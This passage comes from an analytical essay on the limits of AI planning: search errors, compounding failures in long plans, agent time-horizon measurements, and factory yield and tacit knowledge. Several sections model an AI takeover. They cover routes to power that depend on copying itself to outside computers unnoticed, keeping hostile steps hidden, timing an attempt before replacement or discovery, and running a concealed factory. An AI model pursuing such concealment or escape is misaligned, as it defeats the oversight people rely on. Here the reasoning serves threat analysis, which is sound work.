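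As the planner becomes more selective, the plans it accepts end up no better on average than plans picked at random. If the errors have light enough tails and the real values have no upper limit, the average real value of the accepted plans keeps rising instead.

For example, suppose the real values still follow a bell curve, but the errors follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which looks much like a bell curve in the middle but has heavy tails. The highest estimate among 1,000 plans is then typically around 10, and a plan with that estimate is really worth about 0.4. Among a million plans, the highest estimate is typically around 100, and a plan with that estimate is really worth about 0.04.

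A planner that knew the exact, heavy-tailed distribution of its errors would not, on average, overestimate the plan it chose. It would pass over the estimates of 100 and choose a plan with an estimate of about 3.5, the level at which the average real value is highest. But that average is only about 1.0, and once the planner has found such a plan, comparing millions more adds nothing. Only a better model or a real test can help it find a better plan.

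It is unclear how often real models have errors of this kind. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They caution that errors and real values are probably not independent in practice. Reward models are also very different from physical simulators. The braking and carbon cases look more like heavy tails, but they are too few to show how such errors are distributed.

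Checking past predictions may not settle the question either. If one plan in 10,000 exploits a fault in the model, a planner that tests 1,000 ordinary plans in the real world has about a 90 percent chance of never encountering the fault. A safer policy is to distrust any result that looks too good. In the earlier example with the fault, discarding every estimate above 10 would raise the real value of the best of a million plans from 1.8 back to 3.4.

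### When real experiments help

Real experiments can reveal errors that a search would otherwise exploit, but they take resources and aren't always worth running. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) studies this trade-off with 999 vending machines. An operator decides how much to stock using a simulator fitted to past sales, and then demand changes. The "real" machines were also simulated, so the researchers could run the same 1,024 days under different strategies.

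The operator could update the simulator from ordinary sales, but if a machine sells out every day, those sales show only that customers wanted everything in it, not how much more they would have bought. Young's observer, who watched only the lamp in room A, had the same difficulty. Parikh and colleagues proved that the resulting loss can grow with the square of time, however often the operator updates the simulator. To detect such a change, the operator has to place some orders that the simulator rates poorly.

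Whether this was worthwhile depended mainly on the cost of unsold stock and on how many machines the change affected:

- When unsold stock cost little, no strategy beat the original stocking policy by more than a few percent.
- When unsold stock was expensive and demand changed at only a few machines, updating from ordinary sales was usually enough.
- When unsold stock was expensive, demand changed at most machines and ordinary sales did not show the rise, limited experiments on some of the machines typically raised profits by 72 percent over the original policy. Updating from ordinary sales raised them by 51 percent.

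When demand had not changed, the experiments cost about 2 percent of profits. Of two strategies that tried unusual orders on every machine with no limit on the cost, one lost 16 to 30 percent and the other about 90 percent. An operator who suspects a change therefore has good reason to test on a sample first.

The simulator helped in deciding whether to run a test and in estimating what it would cost. It did not help in choosing among tests, because tests chosen at random did about as well as the ones it ranked highest. An inaccurate simulator helped more in the puck experiment of Wagenmaker and colleagues, but that simulator did not have to predict which test would be the most profitable.

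New data can also make a wrong model worse. In some of the trials, demand fell in one zone, and the updating program lowered its estimates for neighbouring zones too, because it was built on the wrong assumption that neighbours behaved alike. Its profits were 1 to 3 percent below those of an operator who never updated. Without that assumption, the same program earned 1 to 6 percent more than such an operator. The sales figures were accurate in both cases.

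Parikh and colleagues also distinguish errors caused by changes in the world from errors caused by simulator equations that can't represent the world. Experiments can correct the first kind, but correcting the second also requires changing the equations, just as more data points will not make a straight line fit a curve.

### How fast the model has to improve

A more intelligent planner could search more widely, build a better model, or judge its own errors more accurately. Whether its estimates get closer to the actual results depends on whether the model and the error estimates improve as fast as the search.

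With bell-curve errors, a modest improvement in the model can offset the added disappointment from a harder search. If a planner takes its estimates at face value and goes from comparing 1,000 plans to comparing a million, its average disappointment rises from 2.3 to 3.4. A planner that put all of its extra intelligence into searching would be in this position, much like the crane company that used a better model only to lift heavier loads. If the planner's errors also shrink by about a quarter, the disappointment stays at 2.3 while the real value of the chosen plan rises from 2.3 to 3.9. If its errors halve, the disappointment falls to 1.1.

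A wider search is more likely to include a plan that exploits a rare fault in the model. The chance depends on the number of plans searched multiplied by the share that exploit a fault, so a search a thousand times as wide needs such plans to be a thousand times as rare to keep the chance the same. Otherwise, the planner has to recognise the faults when they appear. It could check the winning plan in a second model, as Vonich and Hakim did with their weather forecasts, although that fails if both models share the fault. It could also try part of the plan in the real world, if it can accept the trial failing and other people seeing it.

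## How failures add up over a long plan

Trying one part of a plan in the real world shows whether that part works, but a long plan has many parts. A common argument against elaborate AI schemes is that every step has to succeed, so even small risks add up. If a plan has $n$ steps, each step succeeds with probability $p$ and the failures are independent, the whole plan succeeds with probability

$$p^{\,n}.$$

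If each step of a 50-step plan works 99 percent of the time, all 50 steps work 61 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, that falls to 8 percent.

The usual reply is that a planner doesn't have to give up when a step fails. A courier who finds nobody at home can come back the next day or leave the parcel with a neighbour. Suppose each step in the 95 percent case gets one retry, independent of the first attempt. Both attempts then fail one time in 400, and the whole plan succeeds 88 percent of the time. A second retry raises this to more than 99 percent.

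### When trying again doesn't help

A retry fails if the cause of the first failure persists, as when a courier goes back to the same wrong address. Suppose half of all failures have a persistent cause and a retry always fixes the rest. Each step then fails 2.5 percent of the time, and the plan succeeds only 28 percent of the time. More retries of the same kind don't improve these odds. The remedy is to try something different, as the American commanders in Iran did in April 2026 when they sent lighter aircraft to replace the stuck transports.

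Some steps can't be repeated. A demolition crew that brings down the wrong building, for example, doesn't get a second attempt. A failed step can also warn an opponent, who then blocks the rest of the plan.

| Fifty steps that each work 95% of the time | Chance that the plan succeeds |
|---|---|
| No retries | 8% |
| One independent retry for each step | 88% |
| The same, but each failure has a 10% chance of alerting an opponent who stops the plan | 70% |
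| One independent retry, but ten of the steps can't be repeated | 54% |
| One retry, but half of all failures defeat it too | 28% |
| One retry, with all three difficulties at once | 20% |

Two people can therefore agree on how reliable each step is but disagree about whether the plan is nearly hopeless or fairly safe. The 88 percent figure might apply to a company building a website, which can test each page in private and fix whatever breaks, but people plotting a coup face all three difficulties.

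### Guessing at every step

The probabilities in such calculations are usually guesses, and *the multiple stage fallacy*, by Yudkowsky, warns against multiplying many of them. Its main example is a 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver, which listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50 percent chance of clearing each, or about 2 percent overall. After Trump had cleared four, the same figures implied a 25 percent chance of clearing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74 percent, and he went on to win the nomination.

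Yudkowsky finds three mistakes in estimates of this kind. People forget that each stage's probability should assume that all the earlier stages succeeded. They leave out other ways of reaching the goal. They also prefer moderate probabilities, so a sceptic can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into more stages.

The first mistake can throw an estimate off by a lot. Suppose an AI is equally likely to be competent, succeeding at 99 percent of steps, or clumsy, succeeding at 91 percent. Its average success rate is 95 percent, which would give it an 8 percent chance of completing a fifty-step plan. But a competent AI would complete the plan 61 percent of the time and a clumsy one about 1 percent, so the correct figure is 31 percent. If the AI has already succeeded at twenty steps, the chance that it is competent has risen to 84 percent, and estimates for the remaining steps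 should take that into account.

Multiplying probabilities still gives the right answer when the probabilities are correct. Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate that cryonics, the freezing of people in the hope of reviving them later, would probably not work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities did assume success at the earlier stages, and that he had left out alternative routes because they seemed much less likely. He also wanted to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. That request seems fair, since Trump's victory is a single case and unlikely things sometimes happen. But Kaufman's estimate had about thirty stages, and by the thirtieth it is hard to properly imagine a world in which the first twenty-nine have all gone well.

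People who think a plan will succeed can make the opposite mistake by counting alternatives as independent when they are not. Suppose someone lists ten ways for an AI to gain power and gives each a 10 percent chance. If the ten are independent, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one works. Now suppose all ten require the AI to copy itself to outside computers unnoticed, which has a 20 percent chance of success, and that each way has a 50 percent chance of working if the copying succeeds. Each way still has a 10 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is just under 20 percent, and adding an eleventh would hardly change it.

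When failures share a cause, multiplying probabilities as if the failures were independent underestimates the chance that every step in a long chain succeeds and overestimates the chance that at least one of many alternatives works.

### Following a plan that is already correct

Experiments on language models can replace some of these guesses. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested execution separately from planning. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words, then gave it words from the dictionary and asked it to keep a running total of their numbers. The task required no planning and no knowledge beyond the dictionary, so any failure was a failure to carry out simple instructions.

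If a model gets each step right with probability $p$ and never corrects a mistake, the number of steps it can complete with probability $s$ is

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has a 50 percent chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9 percent, it can complete about 693 steps with the same chance. This improvement of less than one percentage point would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it makes the achievable task ten times as long.

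The models did worse than a constant error rate would predict. Alibaba's model Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of having made no mistake fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues changed the record of the models' earlier answers. When they put more errors into the record, the models made more new ones. Larger models had this weakness too, but models trained to reason before answering did not, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

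Reasoning also let models do far more steps in a single turn. OpenAI's GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers with at least 80 percent accuracy, and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one error in every 10,000 steps. A fifty-step plan would rarely fail at that rate, but adding two-digit numbers is much easier than the steps of most plans. The score also gave no credit for noticing and correcting a mistake, which matters a great deal in real work.

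### How success falls as tasks get longer

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives more realistic tasks to AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and work through a task on their own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. The length is the time a human expert would need, not the time the agent takes.

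Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a very simple model fitted METR's early results. In this model an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. If $T_{50}$ is the 50 percent horizon, the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}.$$

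Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes a day's work half the time completes two days' work a quarter of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in those results, had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes. The formula gives it an 80 percent horizon of 19 minutes, reasonably close to METR's estimate of 15, and a 99 percent horizon of about 51 seconds. Ord took the fit as a sign that long tasks are chains of subtasks and that agents recover poorly from mistakes.

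In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had shown that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Hamilton's version adds one number, $k$:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^{k}}.$$

With $k = 1$ this is the original formula, and a lower $k$ means that the risk falls more quickly. Hamilton estimated $k$ at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The difference is largest on tasks far from the 50 percent horizon:

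| Model of failure | Success on a task ten times as long as the 50% horizon | 99% horizon if the 50% horizon is 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Constant risk ($k = 1$) | 0.1% | 9 minutes |
| AI agents ($k = 0.6$) | 6% | 31 seconds |

Agents are more likely to complete long tasks than the constant rate implied, but very high reliability is harder to reach. This is uncertain, because METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99 percent horizon about twenty times as long. Ord concludes that nobody knows which curve is right at that level of reliability. Each step of a fifty-step plan needs to be at least that reliable, so we can't tell from these data whether an agent could carry out such a plan.

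The falling risk also doesn't prove that agents get better as they work. Some tasks are harder than others of the same length, and agents tend to fail the hard ones early, so the attempts that last longer are mostly on easier tasks. METR found that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, one retry raises its overall success rate from 50 to about 58 percent. If every task had the same 50 percent chance of success, one retry would raise it to 75 percent.

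### The newest measurements

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that agents' time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. In March 2026, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, but the uncertainty range was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had too few very long tasks.

METR then added longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the trend continued, models could finish tasks that take a person a working year in about 20 months.

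The human completion times behind these figures are mostly estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a plausible systematic error in these estimates could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, so the speed of progress is better established than the length of the horizons.

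Agents also do less well on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design evaluations for its research, and its staff judged none of the designs good enough to use, though they rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Faisal also reports that the investor Ramez Naam, using internal data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, estimates the horizon for real-world tasks at 9 to 16 minutes for an 80 percent success rate. METR's chart implies horizons 33 to 41 times as long.

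Most of METR's tasks involve software, where an agent can run a program, read the error message and try again within seconds, and failed attempts do no harm. The measured success rates already reflect these retries. An agent with the same skill would probably do worse on a plan of similar length if each mistake used up materials or annoyed a customer. But a planner with plenty of money could give a task to several different agents and keep the best result, provided that it could tell which one was best.

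### If there is only one attempt

An AI trying to take power might get only one attempt at the plan as a whole. Some critics of takeover scenarios argue that the first failure would reveal what the AI wanted, and people would then shut it down or guard against it. The AI also couldn't rehearse the plan openly without giving it away, which is the same reason the planners of Eagle Claw never rehearsed with their whole force.

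This applies only to the steps that would give the AI away. If it tried to earn money by trading and lost, people wouldn't necessarily suspect anything, and it could try again. A plan with fifty steps might contain only five that look hostile. If each of those five has a 95 percent chance of working and can't be repeated, the chance that all five work is 77 percent.

The AI could also wait and choose its moment. Suppose an attempt in an ordinary month has a 5 percent chance of success, but an unusually good opportunity, with an 80 percent chance, comes along at a rate $a$ of about one month in a hundred. Meanwhile, people replace or discover the AI at a monthly rate $r$. If it waits for the good opportunity, its chance of success is roughly

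$$0.8 \times \frac{a}{a+r}.$$

With $r$ at 1 percent a month, this is 40 percent, eight times the figure for acting at once. With $r$ at 5 percent, it is 13 percent. Waiting remains the better choice until $r$ reaches about 15 percent.

For current models, $r$ may be high. Cotra notes that Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Once a company moves its customers to a new model, the old one may have little to do. An AI that expected its successors to share its goals would have less reason to hurry.

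The calculation also assumes that the AI can recognise a good opportunity. It would have to rely on a model it had never tested on a real attempt, and the month that looks best is likely to be one the model overrates. Suppose that for every good month, four ordinary ones look just as promising. An attempt in a promising month would then succeed only 20 percent of the time, and the AI could not tell which kind of month it was without making the attempt.

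## Whether factory know-how can be worked out without practice

Engineers at a chip factory get many attempts, unlike the plotters of a coup, because the factory can ruin thousands of chips and keep running. They need those attempts because a prototype shows only that a process can succeed once, perhaps after a skilled person has thrown away nineteen failures. The factory has to make it succeed nearly every time, with ordinary staff, at a price customers will pay.

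Factory machines also have to be developed from working prototypes into production tools. *Nanoimprint lithography steppers for volume fabrication of leading-edge semiconductor integrated circuits* describes a tool that stamps circuit patterns onto silicon. Researchers at the University of Texas built working prototypes, and a small company developed them further. But a factory also needed the tool to fit into limited floor space, exchange wafers with the machines around it and run reliably, since one broken tool can stop a production line in a building that cost billions. The company went to Canon, which had experience building such machines for factories.

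An AI setting up its own supply of chips, batteries or robots would face this step too. The dispute is about how much of it the AI could work out in advance.

### Yield

Yield is the share of manufactured units that work. Chipmakers build hundreds of chips side by side on a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer, and then cut them apart. Suppose that defects such as dust particles land on the wafer at random, with an average of $D$ per square centimetre, and that a single defect ruins the chip it lands on. A chip with area $A$ then collects $A \cdot D$ defects on average, and the chance that it collects none is

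$$Y = e^{-A \cdot D}.$$

At one defect per square centimetre, a 1 cm² chip has a yield of 37 percent. Cutting the defect density to 0.1 raises the yield to 90 percent. A 6 cm² chip, about the size of those used to train AI, has a yield of 55 percent even at the lower density.

Designers can avoid part of this problem by splitting the large chip into six pieces of 1 cm², testing each piece and joining only the good ones. They then throw away about 10 percent of the silicon instead of 45 percent. This plan needs less luck, although joining the pieces can also go wrong. The formula also slightly overstates the losses for large chips, because real defects tend to cluster, and a cluster ruins fewer chips than the same number of defects spread evenly.

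### Why raising yield takes months

Engineers raise yield in cycles. They run a batch of wafers, test the chips, cut some of the bad ones open under an electron microscope, trace the fault to one of hundreds of process steps, change that step and run another batch. A wafer for an advanced chip typically spends about three months in the factory. Engineers save time by inspecting wafers partway through, running only the few steps they are studying, and starting new batches before the old ones finish. Even so, a cycle usually takes weeks, or longer if the fault shows up only in the finished chip.

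Suppose a new process starts with one defect per square centimetre, each cycle takes two months, and each cycle removes 30 percent of the remaining defects. The process needs seven cycles, or 14 months, to get below 0.1 defects per square centimetre. A better diagnostician who removed half the remaining defects in each cycle would need only four cycles, or eight months. Greater intelligence could therefore save a lot of time, much as Yudkowsky and Soares argue about experiments in general, but each cycle would still take two months.

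Because yield varies by chance, engineers also need a minimum number of wafers to test a change. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in yield from 70 to 72 percent with the usual statistical test, an engineer needs about 8,000 chips made with the change and 8,000 made without it. At 600 chips per wafer, that is 13 or 14 wafers of each kind, and more if yield also varies between wafers for unrelated reasons. A cleverer engineer could learn more from each chip by measuring where and how it failed, but would still have to make the chips to learn about the change.

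### Intel's 18A process

Intel has made chips for more than fifty years, but it still had trouble with 18A, its newest process in volume production, which went into its Panther Lake laptop processors in the second half of 2025. According to MarketBeat, Lip-Bu Tan later said that yields were "quite poor" when he became chief executive that March. He brought in help from PDF Solutions, which analyses manufacturing data, and KLA, which makes inspection equipment.

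Progress had been erratic as well as slow. Intel says it now has a predictable path and that yields on a new process improve by an industry average of about 7 percent a month, according to Overclock3D's *Intel confirms steady 18A yield improvements and 14A progress*. By May 2026, Tan was reporting improvements of 7 to 8 percent a month for 18A, according to TrendForce's *Intel 18A Yields Up 7%–8% Monthly as 2H26 Customers Expected* (2026).

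In November, Tan announced that the yield was "now at 70%". Rojas (2026), in *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*, notes that he did not say what the figure measured. Some chips pass the basic electrical tests but run too slowly or use too much power to sell at full price, so the share of chips that work can be much higher than the share that earns a good profit. Yield also falls as chips get larger. If the 70 percent refers to a chip of 1 cm², the defect density is about 0.36 per square centimetre, and a 6 cm² chip made on the same process would have a yield of 12 percent.

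The monthly rate is equally vague. It can't have been in percentage points throughout, since 7 points a month for a year would add 84 points, more than the entire 70 percent yield. If each month's yield was 7 percent higher than the last, rising from 50 percent to 53.5 percent, for example, then a yield of 70 percent in November 2026 implies about 31 percent a year earlier, when Intel had already started volume production.

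A factory can sell chips at such yields but may not profit from them. Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, had said that yields were good enough to supply the volume but not to earn a normal profit, according to a post on SemiWiki. *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (Tan and Zinsner, 2026) reports that Intel's 18A output between April and June was about 25 percent above target, and that the cost of its main Panther Lake model had fallen by roughly half since January. Intel's manufacturing division still lost $2.1 billion in those three months. *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* (Hsiao, 2026) shows only a slightly smaller loss in October. These losses also cover other processes and new investment, so they don't measure the cost of learning to make 18A chips alone.

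The Taiwanese news site TechNews (2026) reported in June that Zinsner had blamed part of the delay on taking too big a step at once. This fits the pattern in the bridges Petroski studied, where designers ran into trouble when they left familiar sizes and shapes. It also means 18A is an imperfect test of how long a well-planned process has to take.

Intel's next process, 14A, seems to be going better. Zinsner said in August that its defects were falling faster than on any Intel process since the early 2010s. Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected* cautions that inspection equipment has changed since then, so Intel may no longer count the same things as defects. If the improvement is real, some of what the engineers learned on 18A has probably carried over. But Intel still doesn't plan to start high-volume production until 2028.

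### Northvolt and Tesla

The Swedish company Northvolt went bankrupt in March 2025 while its output was still low. Two former Tesla executives had founded it to make batteries for European cars, and it had raised more than $10 billion. Its factory in Skellefteå, in northern Sweden, produced its first cell at the end of 2021. In 2023 it made less than a tenth of the 16 gigawatt-hours a year planned for its first phase. BMW cancelled an order worth about €2 billion in 2024.

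The battery chemistry was not a secret, and Northvolt could buy machines from the same suppliers as successful Asian factories. But a battery factory also has to keep out moisture and metal dust and coat kilometres of foil to an even thickness, all while running at high speed. Car makers can tolerate very few faulty cells because each pack contains many. If one cell in a thousand is faulty, nearly one in ten 100-cell packs will contain a faulty cell.

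Northvolt's failure doesn't prove that know-how was the main obstacle. The company was also trying to make its own battery materials and build factories in several countries at once, while demand for electric cars grew more slowly than it had expected. A more cautious company with the same engineers might have lasted long enough to acquire the know-how.

Tesla nearly met a similar end when it began building the Model 3. Elon Musk had planned an unusually automated production line and promised 5,000 cars a week by the end of 2017, but Tesla did not reach that rate until the middle of 2018. Robots that were meant to lay fibreglass mats on the battery packs kept failing to pick them up. The engineers eventually asked what the mats were for, tested a car without them, found no difference in noise and left them out. Tesla also tore out a complicated conveyor system and set up an extra assembly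 line in a tent, where more of the work was done by hand, and Musk wrote that humans were "underrated".

With better thinking, Tesla could have removed the mats before buying a robot to handle them. The robots' trouble with soft, floppy material was harder to foresee from a drawing. Robot experiments in 2025 and 2026 suggest it would still be hard to simulate. Tesla went on to make the same car in far larger numbers, so most of the unexpected problems could be fixed once the line was running.

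### What the laser builders could not write down

An experienced company can't simply write down how its factory works and build another, partly because its staff know things they have never put into words. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, called this tacit knowledge and wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". His best-known example is cycling. A cyclist who starts to fall to the left steers to the left, along a curve that depends on the speed and the angle of the fall. Few cyclists could state this rule, and learning it does not enable anyone to ride.

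Polanyi also described a Hungarian company that imported a machine for blowing light bulbs. The machine failed for a whole year to produce a single flawless bulb, although an identical one was working well in Germany.

In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of gas laser invented at a Canadian laboratory. He found none that had succeeded from published articles alone. Every group that got a laser working had been in contact with people who already had one, and contact with someone who knew only the theory did not help. One reason was that some of the wires had to be short, which nobody mentioned because at first nobody knew that their length mattered. A visitor who copied the layout of a working laser got the wires right by accident, while someone working from a circuit diagram might not.

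Collins later studied measurements of how long a sapphire crystal keeps ringing after someone sets it vibrating. Physicists wanted to use sapphire for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors because a good crystal rings for a very long time. A group in Moscow had reported extremely long ringing times, and for about twenty years no Western laboratory could match them. A group in Glasgow did so in 1999, after members of the two groups had worked together in person. The sapphire hung from a fine thread, and small details of the thread affected the result, including how the physicists greased it. One of the Moscow physicists sometimes used grease from his own skin. The Glasgow group also learned how long a good measurement takes and how many failures to expect first.

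They also learned by watching that the Moscow result was true. Before that, a physicist who got a short ringing time couldn't tell whether the fault lay in the thread, the crystal or the original claim. Knowing that something is possible makes it sensible to keep trying, and an AI that copied an existing factory would start with that knowledge, while an AI with a new invention would not.

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the same argument about weapons in 1995. They define tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", as quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*. They argued that if weapons programmes depend on such knowledge, a country could lose it when its specialists retire. The United States later had similar trouble with a material known as Fogbank. The government had closed the plant that made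 it and kept few records, and many of the experienced staff had retired by the time it wanted more. The loss was temporary, and the new material is at least as good as the original, according to answers from the responsible agency published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

The word "perhaps" in the definition covers two different cases. The length of a laser's wires was tacit only until somebody noticed it, and then it took one sentence to write down. Someone learning to cycle still has to practise, even with the right instructions. A robot's policy resembles the cyclist's skill in that engineers usually can't read it as a list of rules. But they can copy the file in minutes, whereas the Moscow physicists had to travel to pass on what they knew.

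### Copying details that nobody understands

Intel has a policy for building new factories, called "Copy Exactly!", that doesn't require engineers to know which details of a process matter. They first get the process working in one factory, then reproduce everything that might affect it in the next, down to the lengths of pipes and cables. They copy a detail even without evidence that it matters, and anyone who wants to change one has to show that the change is safe.

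The policy makes sense when it is hard to tell which details are important. Suppose a factory has 1,000 details, ten of which matter. If an expert recognises each important detail 90 percent of the time and copies only those that seem important, the chance of copying all ten is 35 percent. Copying all 1,000 is expensive, but it includes all ten without anyone having to identify them. It also preserves the original's mistakes and slows improvements, because every factory has to adopt them together.

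Companies also transfer know-how between factories by moving people. In 2023, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC postponed production at its first factory in Arizona, blamed a shortage of skilled workers and sent experienced technicians from Taiwan. In October 2024, Bloomberg reported that, according to an executive, early yields there were about four percentage points higher than at comparable factories in Taiwan. A new factory can match an old one almost from the start when the process, the machines and some of the people come from the old one.

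None of this helps with a process that no factory has yet run. Copying can spread know-how quickly, but somebody has to acquire it first.

### Engineers against algorithms

In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023) tested how people and computers acquire factory know-how. The researchers worked at Lam Research, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment. They turned the development of one process step into a game in which each player had to etch a deep, narrow hole in a film of silicon dioxide with a plasma, a hot, charged gas.

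A player chose a recipe, which set 11 values such as pressure, power, temperature and gas flows. A simulator then returned six measurements, each with its own target, and a picture of the hole. Each recipe cost $1,000, plus $1,000 per batch of recipes, roughly as in a real laboratory. The winner was the player who spent the least to find a recipe that met all six targets. A recipe chosen at random had a 0.003 percent chance of meeting them.

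Six engineers with doctorates took part, three with more than seven years of experience and three with less than one. They usually changed only one or two settings at a time. They made quick progress at first, then slowed down because fixing one measurement tended to spoil another. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the junior ones for the same progress, and the best of them reached the target for $105,000.

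The computers used Bayesian optimisation, a method that fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next experiment. Kanarik and colleagues ran three versions 100 times each. Each run started with 32 random recipes and no prior information about etching. Only 13 of the 300 runs beat the best engineer. One run that was allowed to continue past $105,000 reached the target at $739,000.

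The researchers then let the best engineer start the work and an algorithm take over at one of five points. The engineer gave the algorithm the results so far and narrower ranges for the settings.

| Who chose the recipes | Result |
|---|---|
| Best engineer alone | $105,000 |
| Algorithms alone | cheaper than the engineer in less than 1%, 2% and 11% of runs |
| Engineer, then algorithm from point A | cheaper in 20%, 43% and 42% of runs |
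| Engineer, then best algorithm from point C | median cost of $52,000 |

Handing over later than point C raised the cost again. By then the engineer was fine-tuning. Experience helped less at that stage, and the algorithms, which changed many settings at once, chose better experiments. The cheapest method was therefore to start with a person and finish with a computer, but nobody knew the best point to switch until the researchers had tried all five.

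The algorithms were weak opponents by today's standards, because they could not use the pictures and had not been trained on any text about plasmas. A current language model has been trained on a great deal of it, so giving it the same game would show how much of the engineers' advantage came from knowledge in the published literature. If it matched the junior engineers but not the senior ones, what it lacked would probably be experience. All six engineers had doctorates, so the difference between the two groups already suggests that experience adds something a degree doesn't, though with three people in each group the size of the difference is very uncertain. A talk at MRS (2024), a meeting of the Materials Research Society, pointed out that the simulator allows this comparison.

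Some of what the best engineer knew was easy to write down. The engineer's narrower ranges would fit on an index card, and they alone raised the chance that a random recipe would work ninetyfold, from 0.003 to 0.27 percent.

The game also left out much of what makes real factories difficult. Kanarik and colleagues used a simulator partly because variation in real wafers, measuring instruments and machines would have made the results less clear. Players could exploit only regularities that the simulator's programmers had already put into equations, so an engineer who knew that a particular machine works poorly after cleaning could not have used that knowledge. The study is therefore good evidence about the value of knowing some physics when experiments are expensive, but it provides little evidence about tacit knowledge of the kind Collins found.

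### Unrecorded data or practice

People who expect an AI to master manufacturing quickly can argue that know-how is data nobody has recorded. The length of the wires in the laser and the amount of grease on the thread in Glasgow could both have been measured. A factory with enough sensors would record such things along with the results, and an AI could read all the logs and find the pattern. *Mechanisms of Film-Formation-Related Defects in EUV Photoresists for Sub-3 nm Nodes*, a 2026 review, proposes a system like this that would detect slow drifts in a process as they happen and correct the settings. The review offers a framework for the system but does not demonstrate it in a working factory.

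A physical model can also replace some of the data. *Analytics-statistics mixed training and its fitness to semisupervised manufacturing* tested this on another etching problem, using a neural network trained on few measurements. Adding results from a simple physical model made the network's predictions considerably more accurate, even though the physical model was only partly correct.

The opposing view is that know-how comes only from running the process. The best evidence for it is the shortage of relevant data for anything new. Semiconductor Engineering's *Balancing AI and Engineering Expertise in the Fab* explains that each new stack of materials on a wafer behaves differently and has little clean data, so a model tends to memorise the few results it has and predict new ones badly. Kanarik and colleagues expect this problem to continue even with better algorithms. Close to the target,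 the settings affect one another in complicated ways, and a model trained elsewhere needs new measurements.

Sensors have a related weakness, because they record only what someone has decided to measure. Nobody would have fitted a grease sensor to the sapphire thread before suspecting that grease mattered. Adding more sensors reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

The two views conflict less than they seem to. An AI can capture unrecorded data about an existing process by watching people who already run it, but it can get data about a new process only by running it. In both cases the AI could learn more from each run than people do, and automated laboratories might let it make more runs at once. The remaining disagreement is about how many runs it would need, and the evidence so far gives only a rough idea. In the etching game, better methods halved the cost of developing one step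 out of hundreds.

### An AI's first factory

The yield of an AI-run factory in its first few weeks could show whether know-how is mostly unrecorded data or requires practice. If it is mostly unrecorded data, an AI that could study a running factory in detail should be able to build a second one that starts at nearly the same yield, without technicians like those TSMC flew to Arizona. If it requires practice, the AI's factory should start with a low yield and improve over many months, even if the AI had the full design and had read every manual. Its later factories would start with much higher yields, because the AI could copy what its control programs had learned.

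Whether factory know-how can be worked out without practice probably depends on whether the factory is a copy or a new kind. The evidence from TSMC and Copy Exactly suggests that an AI with access to the original could reproduce an existing process quickly. For a process that nobody has run, such as building the exotic machines in some takeover stories, Intel's experience is a better guide, and a first year of poor yields seems likely even with excellent planning. A design that tolerates defects would shorten that period, and so would a planner that found the causes of failure twice as fast as people do.

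Someone would also have to pay for the ruined units. Intel could cover its losses with income from other products while 18A improved, whereas Northvolt depended on investors, who stopped funding it. An AI with a legal business and patient backers could get through the same period. An AI hiding its factory would have to buy wafers, machines and electricity for months with little to sell, and would find it harder to call in a firm like KLA when the yield stopped rising.

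## What happens now when AI systems act in the physical world

An AI running its first factory would have to fix some failures itself and get people to fix the rest. AI systems already drive cars, manage shops, plan routes on Mars and run laboratory experiments. These tasks are much smaller than building a supply chain, but the real failures that occur in them provide some evidence of how AI systems and people deal with such problems.

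### Driverless cars

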